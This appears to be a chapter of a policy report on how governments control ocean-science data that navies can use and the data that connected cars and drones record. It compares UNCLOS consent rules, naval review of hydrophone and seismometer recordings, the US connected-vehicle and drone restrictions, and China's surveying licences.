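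## Governing ocean science instruments that navies can use

Customer checks work only for data that someone sells. Most ocean scientists publish their measurements for anyone to download, often within a day, so nobody can refuse a hostile navy. Governments instead act before publication. The law of the sea gives coastal states a say over who takes measurements in their waters, and the US and Canadian navies review some underwater recordings before scientists can publish them. Review works for sound because a navy can remove a submarine's noise from a recording and return the rest. It can't do the same with temperature readings, because climate scientists need the same numbers that navies do.

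### What submarine crews need to know

Light and radio waves fade quickly under water, so submarines and the forces hunting them rely on sound. Marine Technology News' *A Double-Sided Trident* explains that sound bends, weakens and scatters depending on the water's temperature, salinity and pressure, and on the seabed. A common approximation gives the speed of sound in metres per second:

c = 1449.2 + 4.6T − 0.055T² + 0.00029T³ + (1.34 − 0.01T)(S − 35) + 0.016z

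T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, S the salinity in grams of salt per kilogram of water, and z the depth in metres. At a salinity of 35, a warm ocean might look like this:

| Depth | Temperature | Speed of sound |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 25°C | 1,534 m/s |
| 200 m | 15°C | 1,510 m/s |
| 1,000 m | 4°C | 1,483 m/s |
| 4,000 m | 1.5°C | 1,520 m/s |

Sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly, so it bends downwards near the surface of this ocean. If the speed of sound falls steadily over the top 200 metres, sound that leaves a ship's sonar horizontally sinks to 100 metres after about 1.6 kilometres. A submarine at that depth but farther away is in a shadow that the sonar's sound cannot reach directly. If the water at 200 metres were 20°C instead of 15°C, the shadow would begin at about 2.5 kilometres. Both the submarine's captain and the ship's crew can therefore use the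 water temperature to estimate how close the ship must come to detect the submarine.

Salinity usually affects the speed of sound in seawater less than temperature does. At 15°C, an extra gram of salt per kilogram of seawater adds about 1.2 metres per second, compared with about 3 for an extra degree. Salinity has more effect near river mouths and melting ice, where it changes sharply over short distances.

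Submarine crews also need to know the depth of the seabed. In 2021 the USS Connecticut hit an uncharted underwater mountain in the South China Sea, injuring 11 of its crew, and the repairs have taken about five years. A similar collision off Guam in 2005 killed a sailor on the USS San Francisco. Depth measurements stay useful for decades, unlike readings of temperature near the surface, which can change within days.

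A sound recording can reveal a submarine. A seven-bladed propeller turning 100 times a minute produces a tone at about 11.7 hertz (cycles per second), and an analyst may be able to identify the vessel from several such tones together.

Civilian scientists collect all of these data:

| Instrument | What it records | When others can get the data |
|---|---|---|
| Research ship | Depth along its route, and temperature and salinity where it lowers instruments | Often after the voyage |
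| Argo float | Temperature and salinity down to 2,000 m, about every ten days | Usually within a day |
| Underwater glider | Temperature and salinity along a route that its operators choose | While it is still at sea |
| Uncabled seismometer | Movements of the seabed, and often sound | After a ship retrieves it |
| Cabled observatory | Sound, seabed movement and many other measurements, continuously | Within minutes |

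Export controls cover some autonomous underwater vehicles, but not the temperatures that they send home.

### Permission to study another country's waters

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a 1982 treaty, sets rules for marine scientific research that depend mainly on distance from the coast:

1. Within 12 nautical miles, a foreign researcher needs the coastal state's express consent, which it can refuse for any reason.
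2. From there to 200 nautical miles, in the exclusive economic zone, the researcher still needs consent. The state should normally give it if the project is peaceful and adds to scientific knowledge.
3. Farther out, anyone may study the water without asking, although a coastal state may have rights over research on the seabed.

A state may refuse a project in its economic zone that bears directly on natural resources such as oil or fish, involves drilling or explosives, or requires artificial islands or similar structures. It may also refuse researchers who gave inaccurate information or have not met their obligations to it from an earlier project. Military usefulness is not a listed reason, so a state worried about its submarines would have to argue that the project was not exclusively peaceful or that circumstances were not normal.

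Suppose a Canadian university wants to measure temperatures 80 nautical miles off Chile starting October 1. It must send Chile its plans by April 1, including the purpose, methods, ships, area and dates. If Chile doesn't reply within four months, its silence counts as consent under the treaty, and the work can start on time. Chile can place its own scientists on the ship and ask for all the data and samples. The university must also make the results available internationally.

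These duties spread data more widely, whereas export controls restrict it. The sharing duty protects Chile from being the only country that does not know what the university found in its waters, but it also gives the results to every navy. The treaty does not require a state to supply information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests, which allows a navy to review the data before it is shared.

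The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea never defines marine scientific research, and states disagree about whether it includes military surveys. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts most of it as customary law. It argues that a navy can survey another country's exclusive economic zone without consent, because military surveys are among the freedoms that every state keeps there. China requires permission for surveys as well as research.

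The treaty's text supports the American interpretation better than the Chinese one, because its rules on ships passing close to a coast mention surveys separately from research. Oddly, though, the American interpretation means that a university that will publish its measurements must ask permission six months ahead, while a navy that will keep identical measurements secret need not ask at all. China's interpretation avoids this, but it would give coastal states a power over foreign navies that the treaty does not clearly grant.

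### Floats that drift across borders

Argo is an international programme of about 4,000 floats that measure the ocean's temperature and salinity. Each float drifts at a depth of about 1,000 metres. Every ten days it sinks to 2,000 metres, then takes measurements as it rises to the surface, where it sends them to a satellite. Nobody steers the floats, and at 5 centimetres a second one could travel nearly 800 kilometres in six months, so its owner cannot tell a coastal state that far in advance when it will arrive.

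The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, a UNESCO body, therefore adopted a simpler procedure. A 1999 resolution calls on float operators to tell coastal states in advance about any float that might drift into their waters, and to say exactly where they will release it. Guidelines from 2008 cover floats that enter an exclusive economic zone from the high seas. Under these guidelines, a state that wants warnings asks for them and names a contact, and the operator tells that contact when a float is likely to enter.

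The guidelines give the coastal state no veto. It can ask the operator not to distribute particular readings that bear directly on natural resources, but this exception does not mention military value. The guidelines also leave open whether using a drifting float counts as marine scientific research. Scientists who say it doesn't count compare Argo to the exchange of weather observations.

A navy can use Argo readings from a rival's economic zone as easily as a climate scientist can. The readings are of limited use for hiding a particular submarine, because the floats are about 300 kilometres apart and report only every ten days. They are mainly valuable to militaries because they improve forecasts of conditions between the floats, which is also why weather agencies want them. Requiring consent for each float would leave gaps in those forecasts for everyone.

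### The glider that China took in 2016

On December 15, 2016, sailors from a Chinese naval rescue ship used a small boat to take an underwater glider that the US Navy's survey ship Bowditch was about to recover, about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The Chinese crew ignored radio calls to give it back. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune" US vessel, and China returned it five days later. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. It also objected to American military surveys in waters facing China.

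The glider measured temperature, depth and salinity, and was a version of the Slocum, a commercial model that civilian researchers also use. Nobody could tell from its sensors whether it was doing science or military work. But the legal result hardly depends on that:

| If the glider was | Permission or notice required | Could China take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing scientific research | The Philippines' consent | No |
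| Doing a military survey | None in the American view; the coastal state's consent in the Chinese view | No |
| An Argo float | Notice to the Philippines, if it had asked for it | No |
| An abandoned hazard to ships | None | Perhaps |

The glider was fifty nautical miles off Subic Bay, inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. Five months earlier, an international tribunal had ruled that China had no historic rights to resources there, although China rejects the ruling. So even under China's view that military surveys need the coastal state's permission, that permission would have had to come from the Philippines. The glider could not have been an Argo float, because its operators steered it.

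China's safety explanation was also weak. A crew that hears a nearby ship asking for its glider back can't think the glider is abandoned. The American claim of immunity is less certain than the Pentagon's wording suggests, because the treaty protects state vessels but has no provision on whether a small uncrewed glider counts as one. Even if it doesn't, the glider was still American government property.

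An incident in 2001 better illustrates the disagreement over surveys. A Chinese frigate ordered the same ship, the Bowditch, to stop surveying and leave a part of the Yellow Sea where China claims an economic zone. The two countries read the treaty differently, so they disagreed about whether the ship could survey there. The Bowditch left and later came back with a US destroyer nearby, but neither side persuaded the other. A university ship without a destroyer would have had to comply with the order.

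### A military computer at the shore station

Observatories on the west coast of North America stream live sound from the seabed over the internet. Their hydrophones, or underwater microphones, record submarines as well as whales and earthquakes. Braga (2014), in *The Navy Is Tracking Some Strange Sounds Coming from the Ocean*, describes how the US and Canadian militaries deal with this at NEPTUNE, an observatory off Vancouver Island run by the University of Victoria's Ocean Networks Canada.

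The cable comes ashore at a station that houses a military computer in a padlocked cage. Someone at a nearby Canadian base can divert the sound to that computer, without warning, before it reaches the scientists. The United States sometimes requests these diversions. They happen a few times a month and last from hours to days. Some take place when no naval vessel is near, so that gaps in the data don't reveal naval movements.

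The diversion covers only the frequencies that ships and submarines produce, a range narrow enough that scientists can still detect earthquakes. Military staff check the recordings by hand, keep the sounds of naval vessels and return the rest. Scientists who need data urgently can call a hotline. The militaries also meet the observatory's staff twice a year to hear which instruments are in the water, and as of 2014 they had never vetoed one.

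American officials told Braga that they kept less than 5% of the data they diverted. Tom Dakin, an acoustics specialist at the observatory, said in the Acoustic Ecology Institute's *Ocean observatory audio streams* that the military diverted 4% of all the data and returned nearly all of that within a week. If both figures are right, the military permanently withholds at most about 0.2% of the recordings. Dakin concluded that scientists "hardly miss any data at all".

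That is probably true for someone who counts whale calls over a year, but less so for someone who studies how whales react to warships. *Visualization and annotation of open access and confidential passive acoustic monitoring data* (Juniper, 2017) confirms that data are diverted during naval exercises near the listening stations. The missing hours are therefore the ones this second researcher needs most, and a small average loss of data can hide a large loss in that field.

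Checking the data by hand may also become impractical. In 2014 the hydrophones alone produced 200 gigabytes a day, and Juniper, a microbiologist at the observatory, expected the navies to run out of staff to sort such volumes. Wayne Estabrooks, a US Navy oceanographer, said at the time that it was very difficult to write a program to remove the sensitive parts. AI is now much better at recognising sounds, so software could probably do some of this work, but it would also help a foreign navy search for anything sensitive the reviewers had missed.

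The US Navy reviews sound from the country's own cabled observatory, part of the Ocean Observatories Initiative (OOI). The observatory has six broadband hydrophones at four sites off Oregon, and the public server adds new recordings about every five minutes. Before June 2023, recordings held for review did not appear on that server even after the Navy had cleared them, because nobody had built a way to publish files late, so people outside the project permanently lost access to them. The OOI's *Update on RCA Broadband Hydrophone Data Availability, File Formats, and Directory Structure* announced that cleared recordings would appear in separate folders from that month on.

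### Seismometers and drifting recorders

Uncabled seismometers store their data until a ship collects them, which gives a navy more time to prepare. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American ocean research, and the U.S. Navy set out procedures for NSF-funded projects in *Standard Operating Procedures for Security Issues Posed by Ocean Bottom Seismometers* (2016).

Before the voyage, NSF sends the Navy each seismometer's position and capabilities. A Navy security group may ask for changes, and the two sides aim to agree on a plan for each experiment. NSF also tries to keep the instruments away from naval training ranges. Before the scientists collect the seismometers, the Navy tells them which ones may hold sensitive data. The others have no restrictions.

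If a Navy representative is on board the ship, they take the data from the sensitive seismometers and immediately return everything below 4 hertz. If not, the scientists lock the data away and can send it to the Navy by FedEx. The Navy then has 90 days from the ship's return to port to screen the data. It may remove "only enough data to protect U.S. national security", and must keep the removed data in case it can release it later.

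The 4-hertz limit separates many, but not all, scientific uses from military ones. Most of the signal from a large, distant earthquake is below the limit, and the 11.7-hertz propeller tone is above it. Fin whale calls, at about 20 hertz, and part of the signal from small local earthquakes are also above it, so scientists who study them have to wait for the screening.

The procedure has two safeguards that the satellite restrictions of 2026 lacked. If the Navy misses the 90-day deadline, it must return the data unscreened, and returning data counts as permission to publish it. The lead scientist may also visit the screening facility and see what the Navy has withheld, so someone outside the Navy can tell whether it withheld too much. But the scientist cannot appeal, and the procedure does not cover research that other agencies or countries fund.

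NOAA, which surveys whales with drifting sound recorders, also needs Navy clearance before it can archive some of its data. Its Southwest Fisheries Science Center's *Data Upload & Archive* lists the raw sound and each recorder's deployment details from a 2024 survey as ready for the national archive but needing clearance first. The deployment details matter because a sound is much more useful to a navy if it comes with a time and a position.

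| Data | Who decides | What the navy removes | Time allowed or taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPTUNE's hydrophones | The Canadian military, sometimes at US request | Sounds of naval vessels | Nearly always under a week |
| NSF's uncabled seismometers | The US Navy, under a plan agreed with NSF | As little as security requires | Up to 90 days |
| NOAA's drifting recorders | The US Navy | Not public | Not public |

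The center notes separately that permit rules may keep the recordings from the public for up to two years after collection. A wait for the Navy might therefore fall within those two years and not delay outside researchers any further, or it might be added to them. A published deadline like the one for seismometers would settle this.

### Listening with telecommunications cables

These reviews depend on knowing where the microphones are. A newer method, distributed acoustic sensing, turns the fibre-optic cable itself into a row of sensors. A device on shore sends laser pulses down the fibre and records the faint echoes. Sound or movement stretches the fibre slightly, and the resulting change in the echoes shows where along the cable it occurred.

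Scientists tested distributed acoustic sensing on the Ocean Observatories Initiative's (OOI) cables in 2021. William Wilcock of the University of Washington compared the method to placing a seismometer every 10 metres for 100 kilometres. The four-day test produced 26 terabytes of data, which the Navy reviewed before letting the scientists publish them. According to the OOI's *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Lays Groundwork for Earthquake, Tsunami Warnings, and More* (2022), the National Science Foundation paid for the test partly to work out how to use the method without breaching security requirements.

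*Distributed acoustic sensing for ocean applications* (2025) describes how researchers later found whales, ships and a distant earthquake in the published recordings. Merchant ships are much louder than submarines, so detecting them does not show that the cable could detect a submarine. But *A Distributed Acoustic Sensing Dataset for Vessel Detection and Localization* (2026) gives developers fibre recordings for finding ships near cables, and such open sound archives can also serve as AI training data.

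The 2021 test covered the cable only as far as the first repeater, a device that boosts the signal, at most about 95 kilometres from shore. From November 2025 to January 2026, Wilcock's team and Nokia Bell Labs tested equipment that can sense beyond the repeaters while the cable carries its normal traffic. Noise spoiled part of the data, but the Ocean Observatories Initiative reports usable recordings from 165 kilometres of one cable and 275 kilometres of the other, with the farthest about 350 kilometres along its cable.

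So far, the project has published only recordings with about eight samples a second. A recording needs at least two samples for each cycle of a sound, so these can capture nothing above 4 hertz. The Navy immediately returns seismometer data below that same limit. The project doesn't say why it has published only these files. File size could be the reason, so the match may be a coincidence. The published recordings contain no fin whale calls and would miss most propeller tones.

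In the Ocean Observatories Initiative's *Multi-Span Fiber Sensing Expands Reach of OOI Regional Cabled Array*, Nicolas Fontaine of Nokia Bell Labs says he expects the method to turn ordinary telecommunications cables into sensors "spanning entire ocean basins". The naval reviews would not automatically apply to such cables, because the reviews rest on arrangements with publicly funded scientists, and the companies that own the cables have made no such agreement. A government could require a review when it licenses a cable to come ashore, but it could control only the equipment on its own territory, and the other end of the cable may be in another country.

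### China's programmes and the West's

Western officials often describe Chinese ocean science as disguised military work. Separating three kinds of evidence helps to judge such claims fairly: that a programme collects data a navy could use, that it has a formal tie to a navy, and that the navy has used its data. The first kind proves little, because almost all ocean science collects data a navy could use.

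Chinese agencies, universities and research institutes run a large and growing fleet of survey ships. Marine Technology News reports that the ships work mainly in the South China Sea and the western Pacific, and increasingly in the Indian Ocean and the Arctic. They often release gliders and floats. Some ships sometimes switch off their position signals or send false ones, particularly near Taiwan. It's reasonable to suspect a ship that hides its position during a scientific voyage, but fishing and smuggling crews hide theirs too. The magazine argues that the data these ships collect would help Chinese submarines operate undetected in neighbours' waters, but it doesn't show that any reading from a civilian ship has reached a submarine.

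China's "Transparent Ocean" programme aims to connect sensors from the seabed to orbit. Just Security's *Going Dark* (2026) says the sensors would measure temperature, salinity and the speed of sound, much as the American observatories do, and describes the network as "still mostly aspirational". An expert told a US congressional commission that China had the ambition to build it but not yet the capacity. Climate scientists want all three measurements, so choosing them does not show military intent.

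| Programme | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| China's civilian research ships | They collect militarily useful data, and some hide their positions | That the navy directs them or uses their data |
| "Transparent Ocean" | China plans a network and has built parts of it | That it can already track submarines |
| Russia's research ship Yantar | It belongs to a secretive branch of the defence ministry | That it prepares attacks on undersea cables |
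| The US Navy's work with Sofar Ocean | A five-year agreement to improve naval forecasts and collect more data | That the data has helped a particular submarine |
| The American "Ocean of Things" | A Pentagon agency pays for floats that can detect nearby ships | That US forces use the floats to follow foreign ships |

By this standard, the formal ties are better documented for the American programmes than for the Chinese ones. The Naval Meteorology and Oceanography Command announced its agreement with Sofar, a private company, in a press release, *Naval Oceanography and Sofar Ocean Announce Collaboration to Advance Ocean Weather Forecasting, Data Collection* (2023). The US Navy also owns several research ships that American universities operate. The difference in documentation reflects how open each navy is as much as what it does, because China's navy does not announce its agreements with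 civilian institutes in the same way. The lack of a public document is therefore weak evidence that no such tie exists.

The two countries differ more in what they publish. The "Ocean of Things" was to make its readings freely available, according to *Are We Moving toward an Ocean Data Dystopia?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. At that time the project had released 6,000 of the 18 million floats it would need to cover the whole ocean. Publication lets other countries check what an instrument records, but the sponsor can still use the data too.

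Military data has also helped science. The US Navy began laying microphones on the Pacific seabed in 1951 to track Soviet submarines, and after the Cold War it let NOAA use them to study the ocean. The recordings remained classified, so researchers had to work with them in a secure facility. That arrangement protected the Navy better than NEPTUNE's filter does, but scientists without access to the facility couldn't use the recordings.

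A coastal state can protect itself without proving that a foreign research ship has ties to a navy. It can insist on having its own scientist aboard and ask for all the data, which gives it what the foreign navy gets. This does not help against a ship that never asks for consent, but the state can watch such a ship, as the US Coast Guard does with Chinese vessels in the Arctic above seabed that the United States claims. Those vessels need nobody's permission if they are beyond 200 nautical miles and only measuring the water.

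### The plan to remove American ocean sensors

The Ocean Observatories Initiative (OOI) is a science project whose data any navy can use for free. Its more than 900 instruments, in five groups called arrays, measure over 200 properties of the sea, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Ocean Observatories Initiative* (2026). In May 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would remove four of the five arrays over about 15 months.

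Crews had already begun the removal in September 2025, taking out three moorings off Washington state, as Ryan reported in *Ocean observatories go dark off Pacific Northwest coast* (2026). Those moorings and three off Oregon made up most of the Endurance Array. The arrays off North Carolina, near Greenland and in the Gulf of Alaska were to follow in summer 2027, under the schedule in Edson's *NSF OOI Descoping Update for the Community* (2026). The data already collected would stay online.

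An NSF spokesman said the agency wanted a "nimbler approach" to scientific priorities and new technology. NSF did not present the plan as a security measure, and it would have been poorly suited to protecting secrets. The four arrays due for removal mainly measured the water, while NSF meant to keep the cabled array, whose hydrophones the Navy considers sensitive enough to review, until at least September 2028.

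Opponents did argue from security. Just Security warned that the United States would no longer be able to track changes in Atlantic currents, or ocean conditions off the Northwest coast, where an earthquake and tsunami could damage ports and naval bases. It also pointed out that China was adding sensors while the United States removed them. A letter from House Democrats to NSF, quoted in Eos' *Trump Administration to Remove Hundreds of Deep Ocean Observation Instruments* (2026), made the same comparison and ended with the words "China advances".

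The argument about lasting gaps is the strongest of these. Nobody can go back and measure last winter's temperature, and both naval and civilian forecasters need long, unbroken records to tell a trend from a bad year. Just Security weakens its case by suggesting that all 900 instruments were being removed, since that number includes the cabled array, which was staying.

The comparison with China is less convincing. The US military has its own ocean sensors, as Just Security acknowledges, while a foreign navy has few other ways to measure the water off Oregon every hour. Closing the public arrays might therefore have hurt a rival navy more than the US Navy. An official concerned only with submarines could have argued for closing them or delaying their data. But the decision would also have had to account for fisheries, storm forecasts and climate research, and nobody has published evidence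 that the small and uncertain naval advantage outweighed the harm to them.

Ten senators from both parties asked NSF on June 15 to reverse the plan, and two days later a bipartisan group of senators passed a measure to block it. NSF stopped the removals on June 18, according to its *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative*. By then crews had taken the whole Endurance Array out of the water. Eos put the cost of the network at $368 million and ABC News' *Lawmakers fight to stop administration dismantling $386M ocean observatory project* (2026) put it at $386 million, so one of them may have swapped two digits.

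Scientists had begun putting instruments back by August 1, according to Ryan's *Northwest's yanked ocean observatories start to return to sea* (2026). The moorings off Washington had been gone for most of a year. NSF has promised that an expert panel will decide which observations the country needs and which other sources could supply them. If the Navy tells the panel which public readings it relies on and which it would rather delay, NSF could consider both before it decides what to keep.

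## Governing cars and drones that record their surroundings

A navy can review ocean scientists' plans for where they will take measurements, but cars and drones record whatever they pass, and most owners never look at the recordings. The United States has responded by keeping certain suppliers out of its market, while China treats the recording itself as surveying, which only licensed firms may do. The American bans protect better against a hostile supplier, but China's licences cover more of what happens to the data. Neither relies on officials to check what each remote software update changes.

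### What the sensors record

A driver-assistance camera detects lanes, signs and other vehicles. At 60 kilometres an hour, a camera taking 30 pictures a second captures a new view about every half metre. Some cars also carry lidar, a laser scanner that times how long each pulse of light takes to return. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away, and millions of these measurements make a three-dimensional model of the street. Software can combine the measurements with the car's position to calculate coordinates for each wall, gate and sign.

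Most of what a car records never leaves the car. The onboard computer uses a picture to steer or brake and then discards it. The manufacturer chooses which clips the car uploads, such as the seconds before a sudden stop, and can change that choice remotely. It may want the clips to correct maps or train driving software.

Mapping drones collect finer detail than satellites. Their ground sample distance, the width of ground covered by each pixel, is the drone's height times the width of one pixel on the camera's sensor, divided by the focal length of the lens. At a height of 100 metres, a camera with pixels 3.3 micrometres wide and a 12.3-millimetre lens has a ground sample distance of 2.7 centimetres. Its images contain about 340 times as many pixels as a half-metre satellite image of the same area. Software then matches points in overlapping photographs to calculate the height of everything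 in them. A drone survey of a quarry may therefore also map a neighbouring radar station.

One picture of a military base's gate reveals little that a passer-by could not see. But suppose 5,000 cars a day use the road past the gate, and the 2% made by one manufacturer each upload a picture of it. The manufacturer gets 100 views of the gate a day, or one every 14 minutes on average. After a month it could work out when guards change shift and which days bring the most lorries. A single company can aggregate pictures in this way without using any other source or intending to spy.

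The US Bureau of Industry and Security gave similar reasons for regulating cars. In the official text on govinfo, the bureau warned that data collected from many vehicles over time could show where infrastructure is, what it does and how its operations vary. Data from police, emergency or military vehicles could also show a fleet's size and how quickly it responds. The bureau cited a Chinese carmaker whose American privacy policy said it stored personal data in the United States "in principle" but might transfer it to China.

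### The US connected-vehicle rule

The bureau issued its rule in January 2025. It covers China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia. Under eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the current text, the restrictions begin at different times:

| What the rule bars | First affected |
|---|---|
| Chinese or Russian software that connects a car to outside networks | Model year 2027 |
| Chinese or Russian software for automated driving | Model year 2027 |
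| Sales of new connected cars by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, even if others made the technology | Model year 2027 |
| Chinese or Russian connection hardware, such as modems and antennas | Model year 2030, or January 1, 2029, for parts without a model year |

At least 60 days before the first sale of each model year, a carmaker must declare that its software meets the rule, and it must keep supporting records for ten years. The rule does not treat software as Chinese merely because a Chinese citizen working for an American company wrote some of it. Firmware and most open-source software are exempt.

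The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) acknowledges that Chinese lidar poses a security risk, but it regulates the equipment that sends recordings out of the car rather than the sensors themselves. This is a sensible priority, because a scanner with no way to transmit cannot supply recordings to a foreign government. But the rule's ban on automated driving systems covers only those that can do all the driving. Chinese software that recognises lanes and pedestrians for a human driver therefore remains legal in an American company's car, provided it does not also run the car's external connection.

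The rule also excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms). Heavy lorries and buses can carry the same cameras, and drivers of delivery lorries have more reason than most private motorists to enter a base. The bureau said in 2025 that it intended to propose a separate rule for commercial vehicles.

Companies can apply for permission to do something the rule bars. The bureau considers how much access a foreign government might have and what the company will do to limit it, and normally answers within 90 days. Volvo Cars, majority-owned by China's Geely, said in May 2026 that it had received permission. Popa (2026) reported in *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US* that Polestar, which Geely also controls, did not receive permission, although it builds the Polestar 3 in South Carolina. In *U.S. Bans Polestar From Selling Cars*, King (2026) described the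 two companies as being in the same position. The bureau does not publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot check whether there was a good reason for the difference, such as stronger safeguards at Volvo.

In June 2026 the bureau also began accepting applications from parts suppliers, which had previously needed a customer to apply on their behalf. Akin Gump's *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule* (2026) explains that carmakers may use a product if both it and its supplier are listed on a new registry. If the bureau removes the supplier, the ban applies again. The registry moves the policy some way from a blanket ban towards judging individual products.

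### US restrictions on foreign-made drones

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States. Equipment on its "Covered List" cannot get new authorisations because of security risks. On December 22, 2025, the FCC added drones and critical drone components made in any foreign country to the list (Inman, Roberson and colleagues, 2025, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*). The law firm Pillsbury points out that this includes drones American companies make abroad.

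The FCC told buyers that companies could still import and sell models it had already authorised, and that owners could keep flying them. This was still the position in late August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), but any new model or variant needs a new authorisation, and even a minor equipment change can require one. Manufacturers can ask for conditional approval. Drones on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list of approved models are exempt until January 1, 2027, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Covered List Updated to Include Certain Drones and Related Components* (2026).

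If the aim is to protect data, the result is odd. A surveying company can buy a Chinese mapping drone that the FCC authorised in 2024, with all its sensors, but it cannot buy a 2026 model that stores its pictures only on a memory card, unless that model gets an exemption.

The FCC has proposed to close part of this gap. In July 2026 it sought comments, due by September 2, on banning the import and marketing of previously authorised drones, components and video surveillance equipment from nine companies. Flying a drone someone already owns would remain legal, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) says the proposal would affect drones from China's DJI that carry lidar, thermal cameras or spraying equipment. DJI called the plan a "total reversal", TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC* reports. The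 FCC's December decision had left authorised models alone, but the FCC made no promise about later decisions.

A restricted supplier can also sell its products under other brand names. Moon (2026), in *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*, reported that the FCC planned to act against several companies suspected of selling DJI products this way. Officials then have to trace the actual maker of each product, much as satellite companies have to trace the actual buyer of an image.

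### China's surveying rules

Under an August 2022 notice on connected vehicles from China's Ministry of Natural Resources, a company counts as surveying if it collects, stores, transmits or processes coordinates, images or laser measurements that a car gathers about the road and its surroundings. Only licensed firms may do this. A Chinese carmaker can get a licence or hire a firm that has one, but a foreign-owned carmaker must hire a licensed firm and let it handle the data. Companies also need official approval before they send the data abroad.

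China's rules on vehicle data took effect in October 2021. They classify geographic information and traffic around military zones, defence research sites and government offices as "important data", among other types. Companies must store this data in China and pass a security assessment before exporting any of it. The rules also encourage companies to process data inside the car and to leave collection off by default.

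Like a satellite licence, this system puts duties on whoever collects the data, whatever the purpose. A carmaker that only wants to improve its braking software has the same duties as one that sells maps.

Chinese authorities have also kept some cars away from sensitive places. News agencies reported in March 2021 that the military had barred Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. In 2022 the resort of Beidaihe, where Chinese leaders hold summer meetings, reportedly excluded Teslas for two months. Tesla began storing its Chinese data in China in 2021, and in 2024 some local restrictions were reportedly lifted after an industry association found that its cars met the data rules. Banning one brand does little to protect a place, since other cars have cameras too. Such a ban makes sense only if officials trust the other manufacturers more, and the American bans rest on the same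 reasoning.

Meanwhile, China is requiring cars to record more. Kong (2026) reports in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* that new cars with advanced driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. China's licences therefore limit who may hold the recordings without reducing how much cars record.

### When an update changes what a car records

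A satellite's camera stays much the same after launch, but a manufacturer can change a car's behaviour overnight. Suppose a country worried about a foreign rival could apply either kind of rule to the same car:

| Change after the sale | Supplier ban, as in the US | Collection licence, as in China |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted carmaker's update starts uploading a picture with coordinates every 10 metres | No new declaration | A licensed firm must handle the pictures |
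| The rival's supplier takes over the connection software for next year's cars | Barred without permission | Allowed if a licensed firm handles the data |
| The rival's supplier updates cars sold before the rule began | Outside the ban on new sales | Covered if the update collects map data |

The first row shows the main gap in the American rule. An update alone does not require a new declaration unless it reveals a mistake about where the technology came from. The carmaker could later sell the pictures, and the Justice Department's data rule would restrict only some of those sales. The bureau's 2024 draft would have helped officials notice new destinations by requiring a list of the outside systems that a car's hardware connects to, but the final rule dropped that requirement.

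A collection licence keeps the data with a licensed firm, but it does not address the risk in the second row. A hostile supplier could use an update to stop cars on a motorway without collecting any map data. The bureau cited Russia's attack on the software company SolarWinds, disclosed in 2020, in which a corrupted update affected more than 18,000 users.

The American rule also makes old software harder to maintain. Chinese software supplied before March 17, 2026, is exempt only if no company under Chinese control maintains or alters it afterwards, so a carmaker that keeps using it needs someone else to maintain it. This ends the supplier's access, which matters more than where the first version came from, but the new team may take time to learn the code and fix its faults.

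Inspectors could look for new recording by measuring how much data a car sends. At 60 kilometres an hour, uploading a 200-kilobyte picture every 10 metres produces about 1.2 gigabytes an hour, which should stand out from ordinary fault reports. AI weakens this check because software in the car can turn each picture into a short list, such as "gate, two cameras, one guard" with coordinates, and send only that. China's definition covers coordinates and descriptions as well as pictures, so the legal duty still applies to these small uploads.

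A better rule for either country would require a carmaker to report any update that changes what kind of data leaves the car, how detailed it is or where it goes. Most updates change none of these, so the burden would be small. Officials would still have to test some cars, because a dishonest company would not report such a change.

### What each approach costs

Supplier bans are hardest on companies that already share parts and programmers across borders. Ford develops the software for its Lincoln Nautilus in the United States but installs it in China, so it needs permission to import the 2027 model, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027. A suppliers' association asked whether the ban would apply to "a single line of code". The hardware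 restrictions will probably be harder to meet, since a carmaker must redesign and test a replacement part.

The rule also gives buyers fewer cars to choose from. *BIS blocks Polestar authorization, forcing new vehicles out of US market* (DIGITIMES, 2026) says that Polestar confirmed in a September securities filing that BIS had refused it authorization, and that the company faces a major restructuring of its American business. Bea reported in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (2026) that the rule was still keeping several foreign-made electric cars out of the United States in December.

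Licensing lets a foreign carmaker continue to sell cars but makes its data harder to use. If it cannot combine its Chinese recordings with those from other countries, it may have to train separate driving software for China. It also has to share its recordings with a licensed Chinese firm, which may work for its competitors. Storing the data inside the country has a drawback for drivers too, because their own government can obtain it more easily.

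An American collection licence might also face a legal obstacle, because the emergency-powers law behind the vehicle rule does not let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials". The bureau interprets this exemption as covering only expressive works such as films and books, so it would not protect detailed road maps that cars generate automatically. A court might disagree, especially if a rule restricted publishing the maps, but banning a modem avoids most of that dispute.

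### Security or trade protection

Critics can argue that these rules mainly protect domestic manufacturers, and the drone restrictions are the strongest evidence for this. The FCC (2025) announced them with a promise to "Unleash American Drone Dominance", and they apply to drones from allied countries whose companies China cannot command. China's licensing system gives work to Chinese mapping firms because foreign-owned carmakers cannot hold the licence. One commenter on the draft vehicle rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the threats were hypothetical, and that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason not to provoke a conflict by exploiting weaknesses in cars.

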